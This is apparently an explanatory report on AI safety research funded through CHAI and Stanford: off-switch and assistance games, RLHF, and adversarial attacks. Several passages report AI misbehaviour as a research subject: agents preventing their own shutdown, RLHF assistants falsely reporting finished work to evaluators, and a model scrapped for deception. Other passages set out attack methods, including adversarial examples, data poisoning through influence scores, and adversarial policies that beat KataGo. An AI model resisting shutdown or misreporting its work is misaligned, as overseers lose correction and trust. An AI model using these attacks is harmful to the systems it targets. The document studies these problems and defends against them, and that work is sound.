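If the assistant always waits, the user cannot tell which code it has. On version 1.0, letting the assistant continue is worth −1 on average, so the user should stop it. On version 2.0 the average is +2, so the user should let it continue. Since each version is equally likely, always waiting is worth 1 on average.

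The assistant can do better by running legacy code immediately and waiting only when it has modern code. The user then knows that the assistant has modern code whenever it waits, and lets it run the code on version 2.0 but not on version 1.0. This is the best policy available, with a value of 7/4. A perfectly rational user is therefore better off with an assistant that sometimes acts without permission.

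Garber and colleagues proved that the machine can always defer if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information, or the machine less, can reduce deference under the best policy rather than increase it. So can letting the two exchange a limited amount of information. These results still assume a rational person, a single decision and no penalty for asking.

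Asking usually takes up at least some of the person's time. In the original example, if asking lowered the value of the outcome by more than 3, the uncertain robot would act at once, even if the person never made a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds such a loss, along with a person who makes errors. If the person is rational and the robot has no uncertainty, the robot gains nothing from deferring and still incurs the loss.

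Some recent work gives the machine other reasons to leave its off switch alone. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts the game that Garber and colleagues introduced and proves that a small set of separate objectives guarantees corrigibility in it. Its definitions cover truthfulness, avoiding irreversible harm and whether the off switch still works.

Other researchers have questioned whether a machine should have a preference about shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) re-examines a 2024 theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that can press their own shutdown button or prevent anyone from pressing it. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent, do not depend on which options are available, and concern only the results of its actions. Such an agent will reliably prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen with the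 button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after a press.

The theorem does not cover an agent that has no preference between the two. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) brings that possibility back into Russell's framework, treating the shutdown problem as a special case of the assistance game. For some pairs of options, an agent with incomplete preferences neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good. The paper also requires the agent's preferences about its task to be independent of its preferences about shutdown, so that how it wants to do the task gives it no reason to interfere with the switch.

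## From the theory to working systems

The theory of assistance games takes as given a set of goals people might have and a description of how people act on them. Anyone building a machine based on the theory has to supply both. In 2019 CHAI researchers published several experiments on what happens when the description of how people act is wrong, or when a machine has to learn it. By then, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had developed a different way for machines to learn from people, which companies later used to train chatbots.

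### Why behavior alone does not reveal goals

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. Most people would guess that the student underestimated the work. A machine that assumed the student had planned well might conclude that they wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline. A machine with a different wrong assumption might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that they could enjoy writing it again.

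Watching the student for longer would not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behavior. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. A machine sees only the behavior, *p*(*R*). Even if it can predict that behavior perfectly, at least three absurd explanations fit:

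- the person wants nothing and acts purely out of habit;
- the person plans perfectly and wants to do exactly what they do;
- the person hates everything they do and always picks the worst option by their own standards.

These explanations predict the same behavior in every situation, so no observation can rule any of them out. But they have very different implications for a machine designed to help.

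Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this fails when inferring a person's values from their behavior. They measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation of a person's behavior can generate that behavior, so it can't be much simpler than the behavior itself. Some absurd explanations need only a line or two more than a description of the behavior, which makes them about as simple as an explanation can be. A realistic account, with separate descriptions of the person's values and biases, is probably longer. Reversing both the goal and the planner, which turns goals into actions, also adds almost no length, so every sensible explanation has an equally simple alternative with the opposite goal.

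This part of the argument is not fully rigorous, because a program's length depends on the programming language. But the basic point holds without this part. A machine needs some assumption that it cannot get from observation, such as that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

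### Learning people's biases

Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn a person's biases if it had some added information or assumptions. One version of their method started with tasks where it knew the person's goal, used them to learn how the person planned, and then inferred the person's goals in other tasks. Another version, which had no known goals, began by assuming that the person planned perfectly and then adjusted that assumption to fit what the person did. Both assumed that people plan in the same way across similar tasks.

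The experiment used 12 simulated people moving around small grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. There were six basic types. One planned perfectly, and the other five had biases, such as looking only a few steps ahead or being too confident that a risky move would work. Each type also had a version that made random errors. The researchers gave each method 8,000 demonstrations and then measured how much of the maximum reward a machine would collect by pursuing the inferred goal.

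| Method | People without random errors | People with random errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Neural network that assumes only random errors | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Neural network that learns biases from known goals | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Neural network that learns biases without known goals | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-perfect planning | 96% | 48% | 72% |

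Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming the wrong ones. But a neural network that can learn biases only approximates good planning, and it lost a lot of reward as a result. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact calculation recovered 98 percent of the reward and the best-informed learning method recovered 87 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss far outweighed the benefit of learning. They were a little harsh on their own method, because the exact calculation did badly once the simulated person made random errors, as real people do. An exact calculation that also allowed for such errors might have beaten both.

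The version without known goals depended heavily on its first assumption. Without the initial training on perfect planners, it collected less than 3 percent of the possible reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof would lead one to expect such a poor result. The study, which Open Philanthropy helped fund, involved no real people.

### Cooking with a partner

A second CHAI project did use real people. Game-playing programs often learn by playing against copies of themselves, and Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) asked in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* whether such programs would also make good partners. A program that expects perfect play benefits when an opponent makes a mistake in a competitive game, but a partner's mistake in a cooperative game hurts them both. For example, the program might choose a plan that earns 8 points if its partner plays ideally,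 but might earn the pair only 1 if the partner does something else.

The researchers built a simple version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and serve it for 20 points. The game had five kitchens, some so cramped that the cooks kept getting in each other's way. In each kitchen, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people, and they trained a neural network to imitate the players. They then trained a program to cook alongside this imitation.

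This program did much better than programs that had trained only with other programs when each was paired with a simulated person. The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one of three programs. The program that had trained with the imitation scored highest in three of the kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation, probably because real people learned to work around a program that didn't adjust to them.

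In one kitchen with two pots, the program that had trained with copies of itself used only the top pot, and stood waiting for a soup while the person filled the bottom one. In another kitchen, it acted as if everyone would walk around the counter in the same direction, and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way.

Even a crude model of people was useful, but a planning program given a slightly wrong model of its partner sometimes got stuck repeating the same moves. The researchers also could not fully rule out that training with the imitation helped only because the imitation was less predictable than a program.

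Open Philanthropy was among the funders. Other researchers have since used *Overcooked* in their own work. *BCR-DRL* (2024) calls it a "standardized benchmark" and uses the models of people that Carroll and colleagues trained. In *CooT* (2025), participants played the game with seven programs in each of three kitchens. But *Overcooked* tests only part of CHAI's theory. Both cooks know from the start that they are making soup, so the program has to predict what its partner will do but doesn't have to work out what its partner wants.

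### What a room reveals

People often forget to tell a machine what to leave alone. Someone who asks a robot to go to a door may not think to add that it should avoid the vase on the way. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) pointed out that the state of the room is evidence of such preferences. If someone has been walking around in it for a while and the vase is still intact, that person probably took care not to break it.

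Their method considers the possible goals of the person, whom they call Alice, and works out how likely each one was to leave the room as the robot found it. If *s* is the present state of the room and *θ* describes Alice's goal, then:

P(*s* | *θ*) = the sum, over every history that ends in *s*, of P(history | *θ*)

The method then picks the *θ* that makes the present state most probable. Few histories leave the vase intact if Alice does not care about it, so the robot infers that she does. The robot learns little about the carpet, because the room would look much the same whether or not she liked walking on it.

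The researchers tested the method in six small simulated tasks against simpler rules that penalize a robot for changing things. All of the methods protected a vase that stood in Alice's way, but the simpler rules did worse when Alice wanted something to change. In one task, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was missing. The robot using the new method inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running, so it used the other battery when the train needed it. In another task, the robot saw two apples in a basket near some trees and began picking apples without instruction.

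The method failed one of the six tasks. Alice had started in a corner and had no reason to go near the vase, so the robot could infer nothing about her preferences from the intact vase and walked through it. This failure is awkward because robots are most useful for doing things that people have not already done. The robot also needed to know exactly how its world worked, and the researchers chose by hand which features of the room it should consider.

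*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) removed some of these requirements by training neural networks to reconstruct what probably happened before a given moment. On simulated robots, the method recovered fairly good behavior from a few observed states, though according to the paper such evidence cannot completely replace other ways of specifying a task. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) put this kind of evidence into the same mathematical form as praise, punishment and several other kinds of feedback, treating each as a choice that a person made, on purpose or not, from a set of alternatives. This helped organize the theory, but companies were already working with a much simpler kind of choice.

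### The route industry took

In June 2017, ten months after Open Philanthropy recommended the CHAI grant, six researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method that avoided most of these difficulties. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did not ask people to demonstrate a task. They asked them to compare two short video clips of a program's behavior and pick the better one. Three processes ran at the same time:

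1. The program acted, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusted it to increase its predicted reward.
2. People compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long.
3. A neural network, now usually called a reward model, learned to predict these choices and supplied the predicted reward for the program.

If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the chance that a person prefers the first is:

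exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

A clip that scores 1 point higher than another should be chosen about 73 percent of the time. The researchers also allowed for a 10 percent chance that someone answered at random. Like CHAI's methods, this one depends on an assumption about how people make mistakes, but people are less likely to make complicated errors when judging a two-second clip than when planning a month of work.

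With 700 comparisons, simulated robots did nearly as well on standard tasks as robots trained on the true score. Results on Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour, without writing a reward function for a backflip. For an Atari game, they estimated that about five hours of human judgment would cost $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25.

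People had to keep giving feedback while the program learned. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, one program's reward model captured only part of the goal in the game *Pong*. The program learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies were extremely long.

Researchers now call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models, describes how it fits into their training. A new model can only continue a piece of text. Developers train it on examples of how to respond to instructions. They then train a reward model on thousands of ranked responses, and use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses that the reward model scores highly. They limit how far each update can change the model so that it does not lose its command of language.

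### How it differs from an assistance game

| | RLHF, as usually applied to language models | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| What the system learns | Which responses people tend to prefer | What this particular person wants |
| Evidence | Comparisons of finished responses | Everything the person does during the task |
| What the system maximizes | The reward model's score | The person's actual reward, which the system cannot see |
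| When learning about the goal stops | When training ends | When more evidence would no longer change what the machine does |
| Uncertainty about the goal | Usually none in the score itself | A probability for each possible goal |
| What designers must supply | Many human judgments | A set of possible goals and a model of human behavior |

In RLHF, a reward model learns what people want, and a separate language model is trained to maximize the reward model's score. This is close to Russell's standard model, except that the fixed goal comes from people's judgments instead of a programmer. A chatbot can still learn about its user from the conversation and ask questions, but it does so because such responses scored well in training. The off-switch argument does not apply to it directly. If it accepts correction, that is probably because people rewarded that behavior, not because it inferred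 that they have information it lacks.

Christiano and colleagues did make rough use of uncertainty. They trained three reward models at once and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most, though this made performance worse on some tasks. The program itself was still trained to maximize the average of the three models' scores, much as if that average were known to be correct.

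Recent work uses uncertainty more effectively. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a method that keeps collecting feedback as a language model trains and chooses the responses that should reveal most about people's preferences. The paper estimates that this could eventually reduce the feedback needed by a factor of 1,000, compared with collecting it all in advance. This makes training more like an assistance game, but the purpose is to learn a better score with less data, not to leave the finished system unsure of what its user wants.

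### Did CHAI shape what companies do?

Judging by the 2017 paper, CHAI's ideas played a small part in the origin of RLHF. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their method "could also be seen" as a case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the person can act only by stating preferences. They also cited an article by Russell, among other sources, on concerns about machines with the wrong goals. But they said their basic approach followed work by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for comparisons closely followed another 2012 paper, all of which predated CHAI.

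The authors all worked at OpenAI or DeepMind, and their acknowledgments name no outside funder. Two of them, Christiano and Dario Amodei, had been technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, which also had a separate partnership with OpenAI, but neither connection came from the university grants.

Counting every paper that cites CHAI's work would overstate its influence. The citation in the 2017 paper shows that its authors knew the Berkeley theory and saw a resemblance to their own work, but not that they needed the theory to invent their method. CHAI researchers did not describe assistance games as a success in industry. As late as 2025, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues wrote in *AssistanceZero* that assistance games remained "poorly studied" as a way to train AI assistants, and that RLHF and its variants dominated. Citations can miss ideas that spread through conversation or hiring, but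 on the published record CHAI's work was more an alternative to industry practice than a source for it.

### When evaluators see only part of what happened

CHAI also became a critic of RLHF, which rewards whatever looks good to an evaluator, who may not see everything. Suppose an assistant has to repair ten faults in a program and repairs only eight. If the evaluator reads only the assistant's report, a false claim of ten repairs will look better than an honest report of eight. Training on such judgments would teach the assistant to hide its failures, even if every evaluator were careful and sincere.

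Russell and Dragan co-wrote a 2024 paper on this problem, *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Laidlaw and colleagues cite it to support their claim that RLHF can encourage deception. They also argue that rating one response at a time discourages an assistant from asking questions, since a question may look less helpful than an answer.

In theory, the assistant in an assistance game would gain nothing by fooling the evaluator, because its reward depends on whether it has done what the person wanted. But someone training the assistant still needs a way to find out whether it succeeded, and a mistake there would again give the assistant an incentive to fool the evaluator.

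### Building houses in *Minecraft*

For years, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small worlds, usually with ten or so possible goals. *AssistanceZero* was a large step beyond that. Laidlaw and seven Berkeley colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, built a game based on *Minecraft*, in which players build with blocks. A person can see the plan of a house, but the assistant can't and has to work out what to build by watching. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses and over 20,000 possible actions, though most actions are unavailable at any given step. A correct change to a block earns 1 point, and a wrong one loses 1.

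An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and the safest policy was to leave the house alone. Even after the researchers adjusted the rewards and gave it extra help, it built only 7 percent of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own work. The researchers warned that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might learn to keep the person from building.

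The new method separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network estimates which block belongs at each place and what the person will do next. The assistant then uses these estimates to simulate many sequences of moves and chooses a promising one. The method extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go. With the same simulated person as its partner, the new assistant built 27 percent of the house.

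The researchers also needed a realistic model of a person to train their assistants with. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. Programs that only tried to maximize the score built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Programs that only imitated people were too slow, finishing 71 percent of a house in 20 minutes, while people finished 95 percent. Programs that combined imitation with planning finished 91 percent and produced the best assistants. This agrees with the *Overcooked* results, where a program also needed a realistic model of how people behave.

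The researchers then compared their assistant with two others. One had learned to predict what a builder would do next, much as some coding assistants predict the next line of a program. The other had further training on recordings of an expert human helper.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | |
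| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen real people also tried AssistanceZero. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitating assistant and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They especially liked how it responded to corrections. For example, if it built a wall too high and the person removed one block, it would often remove the other extra blocks.

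This is good evidence that assistance games can work outside toy problems. It is weaker evidence that they are better than RLHF, because the researchers did not test a full RLHF system. They thought people would find it too hard to judge single moves, such as a step to the left. The imitating assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions of expert help, while AssistanceZero could practice on many simulated houses with an exact score. Few real tasks come with a complete plan that a computer can check. The study measured helpfulness and did not include an off switch.

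The connection to Open Philanthropy is unusually clear here because its grant to CHAI helped pay for the work and Laidlaw held one of its fellowships. The result came nearly nine years after CHAI's launch, so a funder that judged the center by the working technology it had produced by the end of its first grant would have missed this result.

### From blocks to language

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested how to apply the method to chatbots. One language model would play a user with a task, another would act as the assistant, and a third would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Because the judge would be given the user's real goal, the assistant would gain less by misleading the user and would have a reason to ask questions. But the judge might be wrong or easy to fool, and a simulated user might behave quite differently from a real one.

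*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar idea to assistants that can talk with users and act for them. It describes the user's possible goals in ordinary language and has the assistant weigh what it could learn by asking a question. To make the test more realistic, the assistant's model of the user differs from the program that plays the user. This matters because the earlier theory often gave the machine a correct model of the person.

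Some researchers who helped develop the Berkeley approach have also tried doing without an inferred goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), by Ellis, Myers and colleagues including Dragan and Levine, argues that assistants trained on an inferred reward tend to finish tasks by themselves when they should leave important decisions to people. The method trains an assistant to increase people's ability to bring about the changes they want, using existing text and no new human feedback. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time. It made 38 percent fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them more often. If a machine can help without first working out exactly what someone wants, it avoids part of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, but it still needs an assumption about which abilities matter to people.

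### Russell's second thoughts about "alignment"

In fall 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information for its article *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. He also said that he had first used the term for aligning a machine's goals with people's in 2014 and now regretted it, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview published on October 7. The English term was presumably "value alignment", which he had also used to describe his 2015 project for the Future of Life Institute.

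Russell complained that people take the term to mean building machines that know exactly what humans want and are perfectly aligned with them, which he called an unattainable goal. He also rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run.

Russell's regret about the name "alignment" is less of a reversal than it sounds, because CHAI's theory assumed from the start that a machine would not know exactly what people want. He still blamed the standard model and used the story of King Midas to explain why, as he had ten years earlier. He regretted the name because it had come to suggest the opposite of his proposal. Many researchers use "alignment" in a more modest sense that does not require perfection, and his objection has less force against that usage.

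Russell's remarks make the slow progress from theory to technology more important, because if perfect alignment is impossible, safety depends on machines that can recognize the limits of what they know about people. The systems that companies sell mostly come from a different method. Russell called for governments to require certification of AI models before release, as they do for passenger aircraft, rather than wait for assistance games to replace that method. He criticized a proposal from Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development instead.

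## Research on reliability and adversarial attack

A machine with the right goal can still do harm if it misidentifies what is around it. In one of CHAI's lava experiments, a robot went wrong because a program had labeled lava as the target. Several of the grants paid for reliability research, which is research on making learned systems behave as intended on inputs unlike their training data, including inputs chosen by an attacker. The reasoning was that nobody should trust a system with important decisions if a slight change or an unfamiliar case can make it fail.

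### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a learned system fail. In the best-known kind, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for people to notice, and a program that had recognized the picture misidentifies it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported this weakness in neural networks in 2014. Researchers usually limit the attacker to changing each pixel by at most *ε*. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, an *ε* of 0.1 allows changes of up to a tenth of that range.

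One obvious defense is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own system and train it to give the right answers anyway. This often protects only against the attack they used. Simple attacks rely on a network's output changing roughly linearly with small changes to its input. Training can make the output curve sharply near the training examples, which defeats a simple attack, but a better attack can still find errors nearby. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) cites a 2017 paper by Florian Tramèr, Dan Boneh and others as part of the evidence for this problem. Open Philanthropy's gift for Tramèr and Boneh's security research came the year after that paper, so it did not pay for it.

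Other defenses also failed quickly. Attackers took five days to break one that relied on transforming images, and a single 2018 paper broke seven defenses from a leading conference that year, as Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) recount in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*.

### Proving that no attack will work

Percy Liang's group at Stanford tried to end the contest between attacks and defenses with certified defenses, which come with a proof that no change to an input below a given size can alter the system's answer.

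Suppose a program sees three pixels with values 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 and has to choose between two labels. It multiplies them by −2, 1 and −1 and adds the results, which gives the correct label a lead of 0.5. A negative total would mean the wrong label. The most an attacker can take from the lead is *ε* times the sum of the three weights, ignoring their signs:

lead after the attack ≥ 0.5 − *ε*(2 + 1 + 1)

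If *ε* is 0.1, the lead cannot fall below 0.1, so every possible attack fails, which certifies the prediction. If *ε* is 0.2, the prediction is no longer guaranteed, because an attacker can change the pixels to 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4 and turn the lead into −0.3.

In a neural network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, and finding the worst attack exactly could take hours for a single image. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang instead calculated a limit on how fast the correct answer's lead over a wrong one could change anywhere within the attacker's reach. This limit could overestimate the effect of an attack but never underestimate it. They also included the limit in training, so that the network became easy to certify as well as accurate.

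They tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a small network with one hidden layer. The network misclassified 4.2 percent of ordinary images. With *ε* at 0.1, the certificate guaranteed that no attack could raise the error above 35 percent. The strongest attack they tried raised it to about 16 percent, so the true worst-case error lay between those two figures.

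Their second paper extended the method to deeper networks and made the limit less pessimistic by considering the parts of a network together. Suppose *a* and *b* can each vary between −0.1 and 0.1, and two units compute max(*a* + *b*, 0) and max(*a* − *b*, 0). Each unit can reach 0.2, but their sum cannot exceed 0.2. Adding the two separate limits gives 0.4, an older technique called linear programming gives 0.3, and the new method gives a lower figure than either.

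The researchers compared the certificates on 1,000 digits with *ε* at 0.1:

| Network | Error under the best attack tried | New certificate | Linear programming certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang group's earlier network | 15% | at most 20% | at most 97% |
| Rival group's certified network | 18% | at most 20% | at most 22% |
| Four-layer network with adversarial training | 9% | at most 18% | at most 100% |

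The last row matters most, because nobody had trained that network to be easy to certify. But the calculation took about 25 minutes per image, and the networks were tiny even for 2018. The proofs also cover only small changes to pixels. Real attackers can make visible but inconspicuous changes, or reword a sentence without changing its meaning, and nobody had a good mathematical description of such attacks.

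Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute partly funded the second paper, according to its acknowledgments. This line of research would probably have existed without their money, since Zico Kolter and Eric Wong independently developed the linear programming approach at about the same time. They used it to certify an error of at most 5.7 percent for a larger network.

### Tracing a prediction to its training data

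When a system makes a mistake, its developers may want to know which training examples led to it. They could remove each example in turn and retrain the system, but this would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics that estimates the answer without retraining. The influence of a training example *z* on the error for a test case *t* is:

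−∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here ∇*L* describes how the error on one example changes as the system's internal settings change. *H* measures how sharply the error across all the training data rises as those settings move away from their trained values. An example has a lot of influence if it shifts the settings in a direction that matters for the test case and that raises the error across the training data only slightly.

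The same method works for an average of 100 numbers. It predicts that removing a number that is 5 above the average would lower the average by 0.05, and the actual decrease is about 0.0505. In a neural network that had not finished training, the predicted and actual changes in error still had a correlation of 0.86.

Koh and Liang also tested the method on a fault they had created. They used records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to the hospital. Only three of the 24 children under 10 in the data had returned. The researchers removed 20 who had not, leaving four children, three of whom had returned, and the resulting model made many mistakes about other children. The influence scores showed the cause, since each of the four remaining children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. The model's weights did not show it, because 14 of the 127 features had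 larger weights than the one for being a child.

The same calculation can help an attacker. Koh and Liang used it to make invisible changes to the training pictures of a program that told dogs from fish. They attacked each test picture separately, and for 57 percent of those the program had previously got right, changing one of the 1,800 training pictures reversed its answer. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) later applied influence scores to programs that classify text.

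The Stanford paper appeared in March 2017, four months before Liang's main grant began, so it was not a result of that grant.

### Groups that a model serves badly

A system can also fail without an attacker. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) put photographs of birds on new backgrounds, so that waterbirds usually appeared over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A standard network learned to rely partly on the background, and its accuracy was 97.3 percent on average but only 60.0 percent on the worst combination of bird and background.

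The researchers found the same pattern in two existing datasets. A program that classified hair color in photographs of celebrities did badly on blond men, who were rare in the data. A second program, built to detect whether one sentence contradicted another, relied too much on words such as "never", which often appeared in contradictions.

Their remedy was to train the network to reduce the error of whichever group was doing worst, instead of the average error. At first this helped little or not at all on two of the three tasks. The networks were large enough to memorize the training data, so they had almost no training error left to reduce in any group. The method worked once the researchers prevented memorization, either by penalizing large weights or by stopping the training early. They then tuned each method to do as well as it could on its worst group:

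| Task | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Sampling every group equally: worst group | New method: average | New method: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Hair color | 94.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Contradictions | 82.8% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

On the two image tasks, simply showing the network every group equally often produced most of the gain. The new method's advantage was much larger on sentences. It lowered average accuracy by one to four points, and it requires developers to know in advance which groups to watch. According to the acknowledgments, an Open Philanthropy award funded the work, which makes this the clearest result of the Stanford funding.

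In Montreal, David Krueger, Aaron Courville and others worked on a related problem, in which new data may be more extreme than anything in the training set. Their 2020 paper introduced risk extrapolation, a method that penalizes a model if its error varies between groups. A model that relies on the background will do well on some groups and badly on others, so the penalty discourages that reliance. Open Philanthropy made a grant to their institute, Mila, in 2017, but the paper's subject is not enough to conclude that the grant funded it.

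### Simulated robots and strange opponents

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked whether an attacker could defeat a capable system just by behaving strangely. Anyone can do this in front of a robot's camera, while few attackers can alter the pixels it records. The six authors were all at Berkeley and included Russell and Sergey Levine. The paper appeared at a conference in 2020.

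The Berkeley researchers used simulated robots that other researchers had trained to compete in games such as sumo and penalty shootouts. These robots had learned through self-play, practicing against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. The Berkeley researchers stopped training one robot, the target, and trained a new opponent to beat it. The opponent could observe the target's actions but had no access to its internal workings. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent as long as the target.

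In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47 percent of the time. The new one won 86 percent of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The researchers then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner got worse against a normal blocker, losing 78 percent of its games, but it now won 99 percent against the strange blocker. In the off-switch proof, free information never harms a rational decision maker, but this runner did much better against the strange blocker without information about its position.

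The successful blocker must have found particular positions that confused the runner, because blockers that moved at random or lay still, which were also unfamiliar to the runner, won less than 1 percent of the time. The attack was less reliable in other games. In sumo, where falling over means losing, the new opponent learned to kneel in the center of the ring. One target fell over while trying to tackle it in 88 percent of games, but the kneeling opponent did worse than normal opponents against two other targets. The attack did worse still when both robots had four-legged bodies with fewer joints, which gave the opponent less to manipulate.

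Training the runner further against the strange blocker reduced the blocker's win rate from 87 percent to about 10 percent. But when the researchers repeated their attack on the retrained runner, they found another blocker that won at least as often by lying down and tripping the runner. The defense still achieved something, since the new blocker had to interfere physically with the runner instead of just confusing it.

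The paper's acknowledgments name no funder. These robots were not especially good at their games, so the result did not show whether a much more capable system would have the same weakness.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit because it played far better than any human, had learned by playing against itself, and looked many moves ahead.

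The researchers trained an adversary on games against fixed copies of the Go program KataGo, starting with early, weaker versions and moving to stronger ones as the adversary improved. To plan its moves, the adversary could query KataGo's neural network for its response to any position, but it could not see the network's weights.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had learned. It won 99.9 percent of games, but only against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a second adversary, which found a more serious weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before.

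This adversary won 97.3 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72 percent when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which would take more than an hour on good consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. Yet the adversary played Go very badly and lost to amateurs.

People could learn the strategy too. One author, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional a win. He and others used the same strategy to beat several other leading programs.

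CHAI presented the study as its own research. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, called the winning approach "a silly strategy that no human would fall for" and argued that every kind of deep learning system has severe vulnerabilities. The experiment tested only one game, so it does not establish the second claim, and the researchers acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The study does show that a program can be far better than people on average and still make mistakes that a beginner would avoid. Players had used KataGo widely since 2019, but the researchers knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before.

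### Attempts to repair the Go programs

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by having the program practice from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47 percent of games against the repaired program, again by capturing a ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied this repair and two others. They put a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defense, training it each time against the latest adversary. They also built a strong Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's design was to blame. New adversaries beat all three, even when each program used a very large amount of search:

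| Repair | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice from known attack positions, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

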